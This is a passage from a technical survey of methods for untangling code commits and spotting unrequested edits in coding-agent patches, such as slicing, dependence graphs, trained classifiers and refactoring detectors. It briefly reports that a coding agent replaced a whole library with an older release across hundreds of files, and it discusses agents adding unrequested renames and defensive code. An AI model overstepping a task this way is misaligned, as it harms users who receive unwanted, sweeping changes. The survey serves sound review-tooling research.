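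Kawrykow and Robillard ran DiffCat on more than 24,000 commits from seven Java projects. Depending on the project, 2.6% to 15.5% of method updates consisted entirely of non-essential changes, even though the count left out whitespace and comments. They checked 3,617 of these updates by hand and found that DiffCat had classified 98.8% correctly. It was less reliable for renamed local variables, the kind of edit in hunk 5. Of the renames it detected, 85.5% were real. Kawrykow and Robillard did not measure how many non-essential changes DiffCat missed.

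A non-essential change is still in scope if the user asked for it. Some out-of-scope edits, such as the new log messages in hunk 6, change the program's output, so DiffCat would not classify them as non-essential.

### Naming refactorings with RefactoringMiner

RefactoringMiner, the detector that Tian and colleagues ran on agent patches, recognises a much wider range of edits. It matches statements in the old code with statements in the new code, records what has been replaced within each matched pair, and infers refactorings from the results (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024). In a Java version of the example patch, it could match `t > 5` with `elapsed > limit`. The replacement of `t` by `elapsed`, both there and in the variable's declaration, would then suggest a rename.

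When a call to a new method replaces part of an existing method, RefactoringMiner can compare the removed code with the new method's body. If they match, the developer has extracted a method. The tool examines the whole commit, so it can follow code from one file to another. It can also match several old statements with the single new one that replaces them when a developer merges duplicated code.

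RefactoringMiner's documentation lists 106 types of edit. Half are in a category called "API changes", which includes adding a parameter, changing a return type and removing an annotation (a label attached to code). Some of these can change what a program does, so they are not refactorings in the strict sense. They are also common supporting edits, so the tool's output can mix necessary changes with unrequested ones, as it would for hunks 3 and 5.

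On a set of 7,226 expert-confirmed refactorings of 40 types, the developers of RefactoringMiner measured an average precision of 99.6% (the share of reported refactorings that were real) and a recall of 94% (the share of refactorings in the set that the tool found). These figures do not measure how well it finds out-of-scope edits. Developers also may not always define a refactoring the way the tool does. *RefModel* (2025) cites a survey that showed 53 Java developers six refactoring scenarios. In four of them, most developers preferred the way the Eclipse code editor performs the refactoring to the version that detection tools look for.

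RefactoringMiner began as a Java tool, and Tian and colleagues described it in May 2026 as supporting only Java. By October, *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) had applied it to both Java and Python, although the version used there did not support C++. When asked to refactor code without more specific guidance, the agent in that experiment mostly made small edits. Variable renames made up 41% of the detected operations in Java and 57% in Python. A tool that detects renames could therefore be useful for agent patches in the languages it supports.

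The two patches that Tian and colleagues excluded from their study show how a correct list of small edits can be misleading. In both, OpenHands, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had replaced the code of jackson-databind, a Java library, with an older release. One patch reverted a development version of 2.17.0 to 2.15.3 and changed 476 files. The other reverted a development version of 2.16.0 to 2.15.2 and changed 111 files. RefactoringMiner reported 1,122 refactorings in the two patches, nearly half as many as in the other 3,691 patches combined.

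Of these, 653 were removals of the `@Test` annotation, which marks a method as a test. They appeared because the older releases used an earlier version of the testing framework. A tool that flagged patches with unusually many refactorings would have correctly flagged both, but a reviewer would have received hundreds of separate findings instead of the one that mattered, the rollback. Comparing the patched files with the project's earlier releases would probably have revealed it much sooner.

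## Program slicing and dependence graphs

Distance and history are indirect clues to whether two edits belong together. A more direct clue is whether one edited statement affects what another does when the program runs. Several untangling methods trace these effects and group the edits they connect. They can separate unrelated neighbouring lines and join related edits that are far apart. Agent patches are hard for these methods because an unrequested edit often affects the code that the user asked the agent to fix.

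### Data and control dependence

A statement is data-dependent on another if it uses a value that the other sets. It is control-dependent on a condition if the condition determines whether the statement runs. The code below is the function from the example patch after the agent's edits, with the three hunks marked.

```
1  def check(conn, limit=config.timeout):   # hunk 3
2      last = conn.last_reply
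3      elapsed = now() - last               # hunk 5
4      name = conn.name
5      if elapsed > limit:                  # hunk 1
6          conn.close()
7          print("closed", name)
```

Line 5 is data-dependent on lines 1 and 3 because it uses `limit` from line 1 and `elapsed` from line 3. Lines 6 and 7 are control-dependent on line 5 because they run only if its comparison is true. A program dependence graph has a node for each statement and an arrow for each dependence. The table lists the arrows for this function. Lines 2 to 5 each have a control arrow from line 1 because they run only when something calls the function.

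| Line | Data from | Control from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (`conn`) | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (`last`) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 (`conn`) | 1 |
| 5 | 3 (`elapsed`), 1 (`limit`) | 1 |
| 6 | 1 (`conn`) | 5 |
| 7 | 4 (`name`) | 5 |

A backward slice from a statement contains every statement that can affect it. Following the arrows backward from line 5 leads to lines 3 and 1, and from line 3 to line 2, so the slice is lines 1, 2, 3 and 5. Running only those lines should give the same values at line 5 as running the whole function.

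Line 4 is not in the slice, although it is directly above the comparison. Slicing therefore avoids a mistake that a distance-based rule would make. But the slice includes line 3, which nobody asked the agent to change.

To trace effects between functions, a tool can join their graphs wherever one function calls another. The result is a system dependence graph.

### Edits in the same slice

Muylaert and De Roover, in *Untangling Composite Commits Using Program Slicing* (2018), tested how well slicing works without any other clue. Their method takes a Java commit and returns groups of edits:

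1. It compares the syntax trees of the old and new code to get a list of small edits, each of which inserts, deletes, moves or updates something.
2. It builds a system dependence graph for each changed file, as the file was before the commit.
3. It takes a backward slice from each edit.
4. It links two edits if either one is in the other's slice, and puts all edits connected by a chain of links in the same group.

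If *S*(*c*) is the slice from edit *c*, the rule for linking two edits is:

*c*₁ ~ *c*₂ if *c*₁ ∈ *S*(*c*₂) or *c*₂ ∈ *S*(*c*₁)

The chains are necessary because two edits can each depend on a third without depending on each other. For example, two edited calculations might use the same altered variable, and a chain through that variable groups all three edits.

The worked example comes from ArgoUML, a diagram editor. A developer renamed `_bigPort` to `bigPort` and `_cover` to `cover` in one method, which produced nine small edits. The five `bigPort` edits form one group because every later use of the variable depends on the line that creates it. The four `cover` edits form a separate group because neither variable affects the other. A reviewer might well call all nine edits a single clean-up, since both renames drop a leading underscore.

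Muylaert and De Roover evaluated their prototype on 388 commits, half of them tangled, from a set of 994 real commits that Herzig and Zeller had labelled. They excluded 490 commits that the prototype could not analyse and removed another 116 by hand, including 53 that repeated the same edit in unrelated places and 35 in which one of the tasks was formatting. They also corrected the labels of 29 commits.

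Across all five projects, the tool flagged 180 commits as tangled and was right about 125 of them, a precision of 69%. It missed 69 of the 194 tangled commits, so its recall was 64%. Flagging commits at random would have had a precision of about 50%. The tool would probably have done worse on the commits that the researchers removed. Those commits matter for agent patches because an agent could plausibly add formatting changes and small repeated edits.

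The tool was less successful at dividing tangled commits. It returned the right number of groups for 33 of the 142 commits (23%) for which the data included the number of tasks. Three computer scientists reviewed its output for 31 commits. They were satisfied with 18, but at least one of them wanted groups merged in ten of the others and split in three. Most of the errors therefore came from dividing one task among several groups, and a reviewer can merge those groups more easily than split a group that mixes two tasks.

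The method also analyses each file separately and counts a commit as tangled only if at least one file splits into several groups. A commit that fixes a bug in one file and adds a feature in another therefore counts as single-purpose if neither file splits.

The method also uses a graph of the old code, which may have no matching node for newly inserted code. The old version of the example function has a variable `t` but no `limit`. The method can therefore link the rename to the corrected comparison, but it may fail to link the comparison to the new input it needs.

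### Definitions and uses

Barnett, Bird and colleagues, in *Helping developers help themselves* (2015), describe ClusterChanges, a tool they built at Microsoft to help reviewers. It needs only the changed files, so it can run without the rest of the project. It first splits any hunk that crosses from one method into another. It then links two hunks if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Both are in the same method.
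- One changes the definition of a method, field or type, and the other changes a place that uses it.
- Both change places that use the same thing, and its definition is in one of the changed files but has not itself changed.

As in the slicing method, hunks connected by a chain of links form a group. *Automatic Decomposition of Code Review Changesets in Open Source Software Projects* (Freire, 2016) illustrates the conditions with a small Java class that stores a person's name. A developer adds an `age` field with two methods that use it, and also corrects two methods that used the first name instead of the last name. The new field and its methods form one group, because the methods use a definition that the developer added. The two corrected methods form another group, because both now use the existing `lastName` field.

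ClusterChanges classifies a group as trivial if it lies entirely within one method or is a single hunk outside any method. It sets trivial groups aside and presents the rest to the reviewer, on the reasoning that reviewers usually read a method as a whole and that changes within a method are often related.

Barnett and colleagues ran the tool on 1,000 randomly chosen changes that developers submitted for review while working on Microsoft Office 2013. The tool found exactly one non-trivial group in about 45% of the changes and more than one in nearly 42%. The 42% figure indicates how many changes were tangled only if the tool's groups are right.

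The researchers checked the groups by interviewing 20 developers from 13 projects. Within the previous three days, each had submitted a change that the tool had divided into two to five non-trivial groups. Sixteen said the groups were correct and complete. Freire reports that two of the other four thought there should have been only one non-trivial group, and two wanted some of the trivial groups combined into another. Eighteen of the 20 wanted to use the tool on their next changes.

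These developers knew the purpose of each edit, so they were better judges than outsiders. But they were shown a division to assess, and accepting a reasonable division is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

Freire repeated the quantitative part of the study with a new Java version of the tool, on 1,000 pull requests from ten popular open-source projects. About 22% had more than one non-trivial group of edits. In 50 pull requests with at most one such group, Freire found no case where the tool had grouped unrelated edits. This is weak evidence because only two of the 50 clearly contained independent changes, so the tool had few chances to make that mistake.

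Freire also treats the 22% as an upper limit on how many of the pull requests were tangled. The two tangled cases contradict this, since both were outside the 22%. In each, at least one of the concerns was in a trivial group.

Trivial groups matter for scope, as the example patch shows. ClusterChanges would group the fix, the new input and the rename (hunks 1, 3 and 5) because they are in the same function, which also makes the group trivial. The test in hunk 4 reaches the function only through other calls, so it would form its own group, as would the log messages in hunk 6 if they are all in one method. Hunk 2 is in a configuration file, which the tool does not analyse. Every group would then be trivial, and a reviewer who saw only non-trivial groups would see none of the patch.

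ClusterChanges also examines only the new version of each file and ignores deleted lines. If an agent removed a login check and put nothing in its place, the tool would miss the edit.

### Names and neighbourhoods

*Flexeme* (Pârțachi, Dash and colleagues, 2020) combines the old and new code in one graph and adds the names that programmers chose, on the grounds that developers tend to use different words for different tasks.

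The paper's opening example is a C# change that mixes two concerns in one function: moving the code to a new colour scheme and changing how it draws characters. Both sets of edits call methods of the same `Driver` class, so a technique based on definitions and uses could merge them. But the colour edits call methods whose names begin with `Set`, while the character edits call methods whose names begin with `Add`.

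Flexeme works in four steps:

1. It builds a program dependence graph for each version of the code.
2. It merges the graphs. Unchanged statements appear once, while deleted and added statements both stay in the graph with a label for their version.
3. It labels the data arrows with the names of the variables and the literal values that flow along them.
4. It treats each changed statement as a separate group, then repeatedly merges the groups whose surroundings are most similar. It stops when no two groups have a similarity of at least 0.5.

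The merged graph removes one weakness of Muylaert and De Roover's method. It would contain both the old comparison, `t > 5`, and the new one, `elapsed > limit`, so it would also contain the arrow from the new input to the fix.

To measure similarity, Flexeme takes each changed statement together with the statements one arrow away. It compares these small graphs with a Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, a standard technique for comparing graphs. Each node starts with a label that records the kinds of flow leaving it. In every round, a node's new label is the collection of its neighbours' previous labels:

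*l*ᵢ(*v*) = {{ *l*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) : *u* is a neighbour of *v* }}

The double brackets mean that repeated labels count separately. After a few rounds, a label summarises a node's wider surroundings. The kernel counts how often each label occurs in graphs *G* and *H*, multiplies the matching counts and adds up the results over all rounds:

*K*(*G*, *H*) = Σᵢ ⟨*f*ᵢ(*G*), *f*ᵢ(*H*)⟩

Here *f*ᵢ(*G*) is the list of label counts for *G* in round *i*. If *G* has two nodes labelled A and one labelled B, and *H* has one A and three Bs, that round contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

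Flexeme compares two larger groups by their least similar members, so a single strong link cannot merge two otherwise different groups, as it can in Herzig and Zeller's algorithm. Because Flexeme groups by similarity, it can also join edits with no path between them if their surroundings look alike.

Pârțachi and colleagues tested the method on 1,612 synthetic tangled commits, which they made by merging real commits from nine C# projects. Of these, 1,373 mixed two concerns and 239 mixed three. The researchers also wrote their own versions of two earlier methods for comparison, and built a hybrid that applies Herzig and Zeller's voters to the merged graph.

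| Method | Median accuracy | Told the number of concerns? |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges (rewritten) | 0.13 | No |
| Herzig and Zeller (rewritten) | 0.67 | Yes |
| Herzig and Zeller's voters on the merged graph | 0.83 | Yes |
| Flexeme | 0.81 | No |

Accuracy here is the share of all statements in the graph that the method put in the right group. It includes unchanged statements, so it can be higher than accuracy on the changed statements alone.

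The voters' score rose from 0.67 to 0.83 when they used the merged graph, even though they didn't use the names on its arrows. Much of Flexeme's advantage may therefore come from the graph, although Flexeme also worked without being given the number of concerns.

ClusterChanges's score of 0.13 is hard to compare with the approval of 16 of 20 developers. Pârțachi and colleagues counted trivial groups, which the original tool sets aside, and could not check their version against Microsoft's. They stress that the tool performed much better in the setting its developers built it for.

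Flexeme left 63% of single-purpose commits whole and wrongly divided the other 37%. Many untangling studies don't test on such commits. The divisions were usually small, since 93% of statements in these commits still had the right label. But a reviewer who received a warning whenever Flexeme found more than one group would get a false alarm on more than a third of clean commits. A genuine out-of-scope edit in an agent patch would also look like a small stray group.

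Flexeme took about ten seconds to untangle a commit on a laptop, and building and merging the graphs took another 45 seconds on average. Pârțachi and colleagues suggest running Flexeme as part of the automatic build, so a report is ready when the review starts. An agent's patch could go through the same process.

### Hunks that the developer can regroup

*SmartCommit* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents an assistant for developers who are about to commit. The assistant uses a simpler graph with more kinds of link. Each node is a hunk, and links between hunks can be hard, soft, refactoring or cosmetic. Hard links are dependencies in the code, and soft links are weaker signs of a relationship, such as similar edits. Refactoring links join hunks that belong to the same restructuring, and cosmetic links join hunks that belong to the same kind of tidying.

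The links have weights, and SmartCommit splits the graph into groups by removing the weak ones. A developer can then move hunks between the proposed groups before committing. The released version can run a refactoring detector first, so it might recognise the rename in hunk 5 as a separate kind of work. However, it groups edits to non-Java text files by file type, which would not connect the new default timeout in hunk 2 with the fix.

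To test SmartCommit, Shen and colleagues made 3,000 synthetic tangled commits from ten open-source projects. Its median accuracy was between 71% and 84% without help from a developer. They also studied its use by 83 engineers at an international IT company over nine months, and concluded that it significantly helped the engineers make single-purpose commits with acceptable time and effort.

The field study is the longest trial of any of the four methods, but its users had just written the code and knew why they had made each edit. The reviewer of an agent's patch lacks that knowledge. A reviewer who has the request can judge whether the user asked for a hunk, but may have to work out whether the fix needs it before moving it to another group.

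### Unrequested edits that feed the fix

In the example patch, a data-dependence arrow runs from the rename in hunk 5 to the corrected comparison in hunk 1, because line 3 sets the variable that line 5 compares. Another runs from the new input in hunk 3 to the same comparison. The two arrows differ only in their variable names. A rule that follows every data dependence will group both edits with the fix, although only the new input is in scope.

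The graph is correct, because the patched comparison does need line 3. The mistake is treating dependence as evidence of a shared purpose. Any fix that reads the user's setting has to get the limit from somewhere, but this fix depends on the rename only because the agent chose to make it.

Names are unlikely to help here, because `elapsed` appears in both lines, just as `limit` appears in both the signature and the comparison. Undoing the rename first, as DiffCat does, would remove the link.

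That remedy works only for edits that don't change the program's behaviour. Suppose the agent had also changed line 3 to read the time from a different clock. The new clock would affect the comparison in the same way as the rename, but restoring the old variable name would not undo the clock change.

Defensive code causes the same problem through control dependence. If an agent adds `if conn is None: return` at the top of the function, every later statement runs only if `conn` is not `None`. The comparison is then control-dependent on the check, so a backward slice from the fix includes the check. Most of the large over-edits in Zhu and colleagues' study contained defensive code, so this is probably a common way for unrequested edits to be grouped with the fix.

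Muylaert and De Roover acknowledge that slicing may not separate unrelated tasks that touch overlapping code, and they see no way to fix this with slicing alone. The problem would probably arise more often in agent patches than in the tests of Flexeme and SmartCommit, because those tests, like Herzig and Zeller's, use merged commits.

### Related edits with no link

Edits can also share a purpose without any dependence between them. The fix needs the new default timeout in hunk 2, which is in a configuration file. A graph built only from program code has no node for the timeout, so no arrow can connect it to line 1, where the function reads the setting. The test in hunk 4 has a path to the fix only if the graph includes the intermediate functions that the test calls. A tool that builds a separate graph for each file would miss that path.

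Hunk 6 shows the same problem inside an unrequested change. The three log messages serve one purpose, but changing the text of one has no effect on the others, so the slicing method would put each in its own group. ClusterChanges would keep them together if they were in the same method. Flexeme might also keep them together, because similar log calls tend to have similar surroundings.

Even a dependence graph of the whole code base would therefore group hunks 1, 3, 4 and 5 and leave hunk 2 outside, just as the pair scores did.

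Unlinked edits are common in human commits too. One JRuby commit that Muylaert and De Roover excluded from their evaluation added a check for missing values to several separate methods. In a pull request that Freire examined, a developer renamed local variables from `t` to `e` in several places, and the tool put the renames in different groups.

*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Elasticsearch, a search engine. A developer changed a test to create, search and then delete an additional set of indexes. The three edits are in separate loops, and each hard-codes the indexes' name instead of reading it from a shared variable. No data or control dependence connects the edits, although together they make one complete change.

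To measure how common this is, Hou and colleagues sampled commits from two C# projects in Flexeme's test set. Two of the researchers independently labelled each commit using dependency analysis tools, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

| Project | Commits sampled | Commits with related edits but no explicit dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 374 | 70.86% |
| Nancy | 360 | 62.22% |

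The percentages count commits that contain at least some edits of this kind, so they don't mean that two thirds of related edits have no link. Some of these edits may still end up in the same group because each is linked to a third edit. The researchers were also arguing for their own method, which looks for implicit relationships. Judging whether two edits are related in meaning also leaves room for interpretation. Even so, a method that relies only on data and control dependence would risk splitting a single concern in most of the commits they sampled.

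Adding weaker links can reduce the splitting, but it also creates false connections. Muylaert and De Roover describe an earlier method by Tao and Kim that combines slicing with text comparison to connect edits such as the same `.clone()` call added in several places. Tao and Kim reported a case where the text comparison joined changes that did not belong together. Later methods train neural networks on dependence graphs, so the weight of each clue comes from past commits instead of hand-written rules.

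## Classifiers trained on past changes

Herzig and Zeller manually chose their clues and how to combine them. Given enough edits whose correct grouping is known, a program can estimate the best combination instead. Most such methods work in two stages. A classifier predicts whether each pair of edits belongs together, and a clustering algorithm then groups the edits based on these predictions.

### Pairs of edits as training examples

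A patch with *n* edits contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the six hunks of the example patch give 15. The six pairs among hunks 1 to 4 belong together, and the other nine do not. Each pair becomes one training example, with a list of features, such as whether both edits are in the same class, and a label for whether the edits belong together.

Pairs are convenient because the answers, "same" or "different", mean the same thing in every patch, so a classifier can learn to predict them. It can't learn to predict group numbers directly, because "group 2" in one patch is unrelated to "group 2" in another.

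A classifier's pairwise predictions for a patch may contradict each other. It might link hunk 1 to hunk 3 and hunk 3 to hunk 5, but separate hunk 1 from hunk 5. The clustering stage has to resolve these conflicts, and a few wrong predictions can put many edits in the wrong group, so high accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee equally accurate groups.

### EpiceaUntangler and the editing log

Dias and colleagues built EpiceaUntangler for Pharo, a programming environment for a dialect of Smalltalk. Smalltalk code does not declare variable types, so it is hard to work out which method calls which without running the program. Two of Herzig and Zeller's five voters depend on that sort of analysis, which Dias and colleagues replaced with a record of how the developer worked.

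A logging program called Epicea runs inside the environment and records an edit whenever the developer saves a class or method. Three saves of the same method produce three edits, each with its own time and content. Epicea also records when the developer runs tests. From this log and the code, EpiceaUntangler computes 13 features for each pair of edits:

| What the features describe | Features |
|---|---|
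| Place in the code | Same package; same class; methods with the same name |
| Kind of edit | Both edits only change formatting |
| Testing | Both edits fall between the same two test runs |
| Distance in the log | Seconds between the edits; number of other edits between them |
| Method calls | Whether the methods call each other; number of calls they share; number of calls that both edits add or remove |
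| Variables | Whether one edit defines a variable that the other uses; number of variables they share; number that both edits start or stop using |

To get correct answers for training, the researchers asked seven Pharo developers to sort their own edits into tasks at every commit for four months. Five could not spare the time, and their data was too sparse and inconsistent to use. The other two, including Dias, sorted 24,776 edits into 417 groups.

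The classifier is a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether less than a minute separates the edits, and is trained on a different random sample of the data. The share of trees that label a pair "same" is the pair's score, between 0 and 1. The forest classified 96% of pairs correctly, compared with only 68% for logistic regression, which adds up the features with a fixed weight for each. Logistic regression linked nearly all the pairs that belonged together, but more than half of the pairs it linked did not.

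Dias and colleagues then measured how much each feature contributed to the forest's accuracy. The three that contributed most were the time between two edits, the number of other edits between them and whether both changed the same class. A forest that used only these three was still 95% accurate when its training and test data came from the same developer, and more than 88% accurate when the data came from different developers.

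Judging from the reported precision and recall, only about a quarter of the test pairs belonged together, so always answering "different" would have been right about 75% of the time. The 95% figure may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers split the pairs randomly between training and testing, and pairs from one editing session could end up in both sets.

EpiceaUntangler forms groups by repeated merging, as Herzig and Zeller's algorithm does, but it does not need the number of tasks in advance. The result is a tree of merges, each with a similarity level, and the tool cuts the tree where the gap between levels is widest.

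Six other developers then used the tool in their daily work for two weeks. At each commit it showed them its proposed groups, and they moved any edits in the wrong group. The median share of edits already in the right group was 91%, but the mean was only 75%, because the tool did very badly on some commits. Dias and colleagues looked for a common cause of the worst results and found none. They acknowledge that seeing the proposed groups first may have influenced the developers' answers. Several participants disliked looking through so many intermediate edits, and one found it "a bit painful to check everything".

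### What a finished commit leaves out

The two strongest features do not exist in a finished commit. Git stores the code before and after, with one set of times for the whole commit, so every pair of hunks has a time difference of zero. Git also does not store the order of the edits, and a patch lists hunks by file and line number instead. The third feature, whether two edits are in the same class, is still available, but it contributed far less than the other two.

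If the function in the example patch belonged to a class, that remaining feature would produce the same error as the file rule, linking hunks 1, 3 and 5 and leaving out the configuration change in hunk 2.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026) points out that the tool can run only where edits are recorded as they happen. A coding agent's session log might supply the same features. But timing mostly shows when a developer switched tasks. If someone renames a variable while correcting the line below it, there is no gap between the two edits, and a classifier that relies on timing would probably group them together.

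### From statements to vectors

*UTANGO* presents a method, UTango, that needs only the code before and after a commit. It uses features learned by a neural network instead of hand-made ones. The network produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each changed statement and is trained to give similar vectors to statements with the same concern.

1. UTango builds the same merged graph of the old and new code as Flexeme.
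2. It breaks each statement into tokens, looks up a vector for each token and takes the average. It then adds three numbers that record whether the statement is in the old code, the new code or both.
3. A graph convolutional network updates each statement's vector by mixing in the vectors of the statements it has arrows to or from.
4. For each changed statement, UTango collects the unchanged statements up to two arrows away. Another layer of the network condenses their vectors into a single context vector.
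5. UTango multiplies the context vector by the statement's own vector. The result represents the statement in its surroundings.

The third step repeats over several layers. After the first, each layer computes

*H*ₗ₊₁ = σ(*A* *H*ₗ *W*ₗ)

Each row of *H*ₗ is one statement's vector at layer *l*. The matrix *A* records which statements are linked, scaled by how many links each has, and also links each statement to itself. Training sets the weights in *W*ₗ, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each layer brings in information from one arrow further away, much like each round of relabelling in Flexeme's graph kernel. But Flexeme counts exact matches between labels, whereas UTango learns which parts of the surroundings matter.

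The context vector is there because identical edits can serve different purposes. In one commit to JHotDraw, a Java drawing library, a developer added the same check, `figure.isSelectable()`, to two methods. One addition fixed a bug in dragging figures and the other a bug in hovering over them, and only the surrounding code distinguishes the two.

Context is less useful when the edits are close together. In the example function, changed lines 1, 3 and 5 each have the same unchanged statements within two arrows (lines 2, 4, 6 and 7), so all three get the same context vector. The rename and the fix can then differ only in the changed lines' own vectors, which step 3 has already mixed because the lines depend on each other.

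### How UTango learns to cluster

Like Flexeme, UTango starts with each changed statement as its own group and merges the most similar groups until no similarity exceeds a threshold, *T*. The similarity of groups *P* and *Q* is the average over all pairs with one statement from each:

sim(*P*, *Q*) = (1 / |*P*||*Q*|) Σ cos(*V*ₚ, *V*_q)

Here *V*ₚ and *V*_q are the final vectors of statements *p* and *q*, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Averaging gives one misleading link less influence than it has in Herzig and Zeller's algorithm, and one dissimilar pair less influence than it has in Flexeme.

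During training, UTango compares its groups with the correct ones and adjusts the network's weights and *T* to reduce the error. Since group numbers are arbitrary, it tries every way of matching the predicted groups to the correct ones and uses the smallest error. *UTANGO* describes this as manageable because commits rarely contain more than six concerns, although some of its Java test commits contain as many as 32.

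UTango's final step groups related edits that don't depend on each other. It runs a clone detector, which finds similar pieces of code. If most of the statements in a set of clones are in one group, UTango moves the others there too. In another JHotDraw commit, a developer replaced `null` with `Collections.emptyList()` in three similar declarations to fix a single bug. No data passes between the declarations, but they are clones, so this step can put them in the same group. It might do the same for the three log messages in hunk 6 of the example patch if the statements around them are alike.

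The main measure in these experiments is changed-statement accuracy, the share of changed statements that a method puts in the right group. On Flexeme's set of synthetic C# commits, UTango reached 45%, compared with 33% for Flexeme. Flexeme's accuracy on these commits is 81% when unchanged statements are also counted. On a new set of more than 14,000 synthetic Java commits, UTango reached 34%, compared with 30% for SmartCommit.

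Removing the context vectors lowered UTango's accuracy on the C# commits from 45% to 40%, and removing clone detection lowered it to 43%. Using the whole graph as context also lowered accuracy, to 41%, probably because most of the added statements had nothing to do with the edit.

UTango grouped every changed statement correctly in only 19 of the roughly 160 C# test commits, and Flexeme in 13. UTango was most accurate on concerns with up to 22 changed statements, at 47% to 54%, and least accurate on very large ones. Training took 1.75 hours on the C# data and 17 hours on the Java data, after which UTango could divide a commit in a few seconds.

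### Hidden dependencies

UTango's graph covers the code near each edit. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detect Hidden Dependency to Untangle Commits*, argue that this local view misses cases where related edits have no dependence between them or unrelated edits have an obvious one. The rename in hunk 5 is an example of the second case.

The HD-GNN method uses a graph with two levels. The lower level contains statements and the dependences between them. The upper level contains larger program entities, such as classes and methods, and the references between them. The graph neural network combines information from every part of the upper level that contains an edit, even if no path connects those parts. It then classifies pairs of edits as related or unrelated. The network infers "hidden dependencies" from this wider context, so they need not appear as dependences or references in the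 graph.

Hou and colleagues, who later proposed a competing method, collected the changed-statement accuracy of HD-GNN and earlier methods on the same two sets of synthetic commits:

| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| All edits in one group | Not reported | 17% |
| One group per file | Not reported | 24% |
| SmartCommit | Not reported | 30% |
| Flexeme | 34% | Not reported |
| UTango | 46% | 34% |
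| HD-GNN | 50% | 38% |

HD-GNN is therefore about four percentage points ahead of UTango on both sets. Fan and colleagues report average improvements over existing methods in general of 25% on the C# commits and 19.2% on the Java ones. They also found HD-GNN far better than the earlier methods on 600 commits that people had checked by hand.

Hou and colleagues describe a hidden dependency as an abstract numerical feature that does not explain why two edits are linked. A reviewer told that an edit is unrelated to the rest of a patch would have to trust the result or work out the reason independently. Hou and colleagues also argue that HD-GNN would miss the connection between the three index edits in their Elasticsearch example.

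### Detecting tangled commits before dividing them

All the accuracy figures above for UTango and HD-GNN measure how well the methods group edits in commits already known to be tangled, not how well they would recognise a tangled commit among ordinary ones. Yet recognising a tangled commit would be enough to warn a reviewer about a patch, and the reviewer could then find the extra edits by reading.

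It is hard to turn predictions about pairs of edits into such a warning. EpiceaUntangler's three-feature random forest recognised 82% of the pairs that belonged together. At that rate, it would wrongly separate two or three of the 15 pairs in a single-purpose patch with six edits. A tool that warned whenever any pair looked unrelated would flag most clean patches of that size. Clustering corrects some of these errors, but Flexeme's clustering still split 37% of single-purpose commits.

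Xu, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Untangling Composite Commits via Attributed Graph Modeling*, detect tangled ("composite") commits in a separate step from untangling them. Their method first builds a graph of the statements in a commit, linking them by the usual dependences and by shared parts of words, such as `timeout` in two variable names. A pretrained language model supplies a vector for each statement. A neural network trained on graphs of tangled and single-purpose commits then classifies the whole commit as one or the other.

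Only commits classified as tangled go on to the next stage, where a deeper network combines information from statements several links apart. A clustering algorithm called affinity propagation then forms the groups without needing the number of groups in advance. Checking for tangling first helps avoid splitting clean commits, but any tangled commit that the detector misses remains unsplit.

Xu and colleagues evaluated the two stages separately on nine C# projects:

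| Task | Measure | Relative improvement over earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting tangled commits | F1 | 89.7% |
| Detecting tangled commits | Accuracy | 7.6% |
| Detecting and then dividing, on a mix of tangled and single-purpose commits | Grouping accuracy | 5.1% on average |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Its maximum is 1, so a score that rose by 89.7% started at about 0.53 or lower. Accuracy rose much less, which often happens when one class is much more common than the other. If most commits are single-purpose, a detector can miss many tangled ones and still have high accuracy. F1 is therefore more informative here, but a large relative gain doesn't show how many warnings would be false.

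*Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* describes a fine-tuned language model that identifies which kinds of concern a commit contains, but not which lines belong to each.

### Labels, parsers and new projects

Training a classifier requires past changes that someone has already separated by concern, and such data is scarce and takes a lot of work to produce. The developers who made the edits are the best judges, but five of the seven in the EpiceaUntangler study gave up. UTango was therefore trained on real commits that the researchers merged automatically, much as Herzig and Zeller did for their tests. The training data excludes commits whose messages used words such as "fix", "bug" or "feature" more than once, since these might already have been tangled.

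A developer who fixes a bug and renames a nearby variable may mention only the fix. The commit then passes this filter as single-purpose, and the training data labels the rename and the fix as the same concern. Such examples may be fairly common, given how many refactorings Herbold's labellers found in bug fixes. A classifier trained on them would learn to group small, unmentioned clean-ups with the main change, although those are the edits a scope check most needs to separate.

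The graph methods also need a program that can parse code in each language and trace its dependences. Hou and colleagues used one for C# and another for Java. A Python project would need a third, and Python training data. More training data would not help with edits outside the parsed code, such as the configuration change in hunk 2. Formatting changes also add no dependences, and Hou and colleagues point out that such changes may end up in an arbitrary group.

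There is little evidence on how well a trained model works on a new project. *UTANGO* compares training on a single project with training across projects and finds similar results: 47% and 46% for one C# project, and 34% and 32% for one Java project. But the cross-project figures are identical to those from the main experiments, which trained on the oldest 80% of commits from all projects together, so the training data could have included earlier commits from the project under test. The researchers did not run the stricter test of leaving one project out of training entirely, because they wanted to train only on commits older than the test commits, and the oldest projects would have had too few older commits to train on.

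Accuracy also depends on the amount of training history. UTango's accuracy on the C# commits fell from 45% to 37% when the share used for training dropped from 80% to 60%, though the test set also changed. EpiceaUntangler needed much less data. With 200 edits, two to five days of one developer's work, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of its accuracy with 800. More data from one developer made it slightly worse at classifying a second developer's edits, which Dias and colleagues attribute to overfitting to individual habits. Combining both developers' data avoided the problem, but only for those two. A model trained on human edits could have similar trouble with an agent that works in a different order or at a different pace.

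## Language models that read the change

A large language model can group edits without a parser for each programming language or a set of past changes that someone has already separated. Because it was trained on large amounts of code and text, it can use clues that a dependence graph leaves out, such as what a function's name means or what a configuration setting is for.

### One model and one prompt

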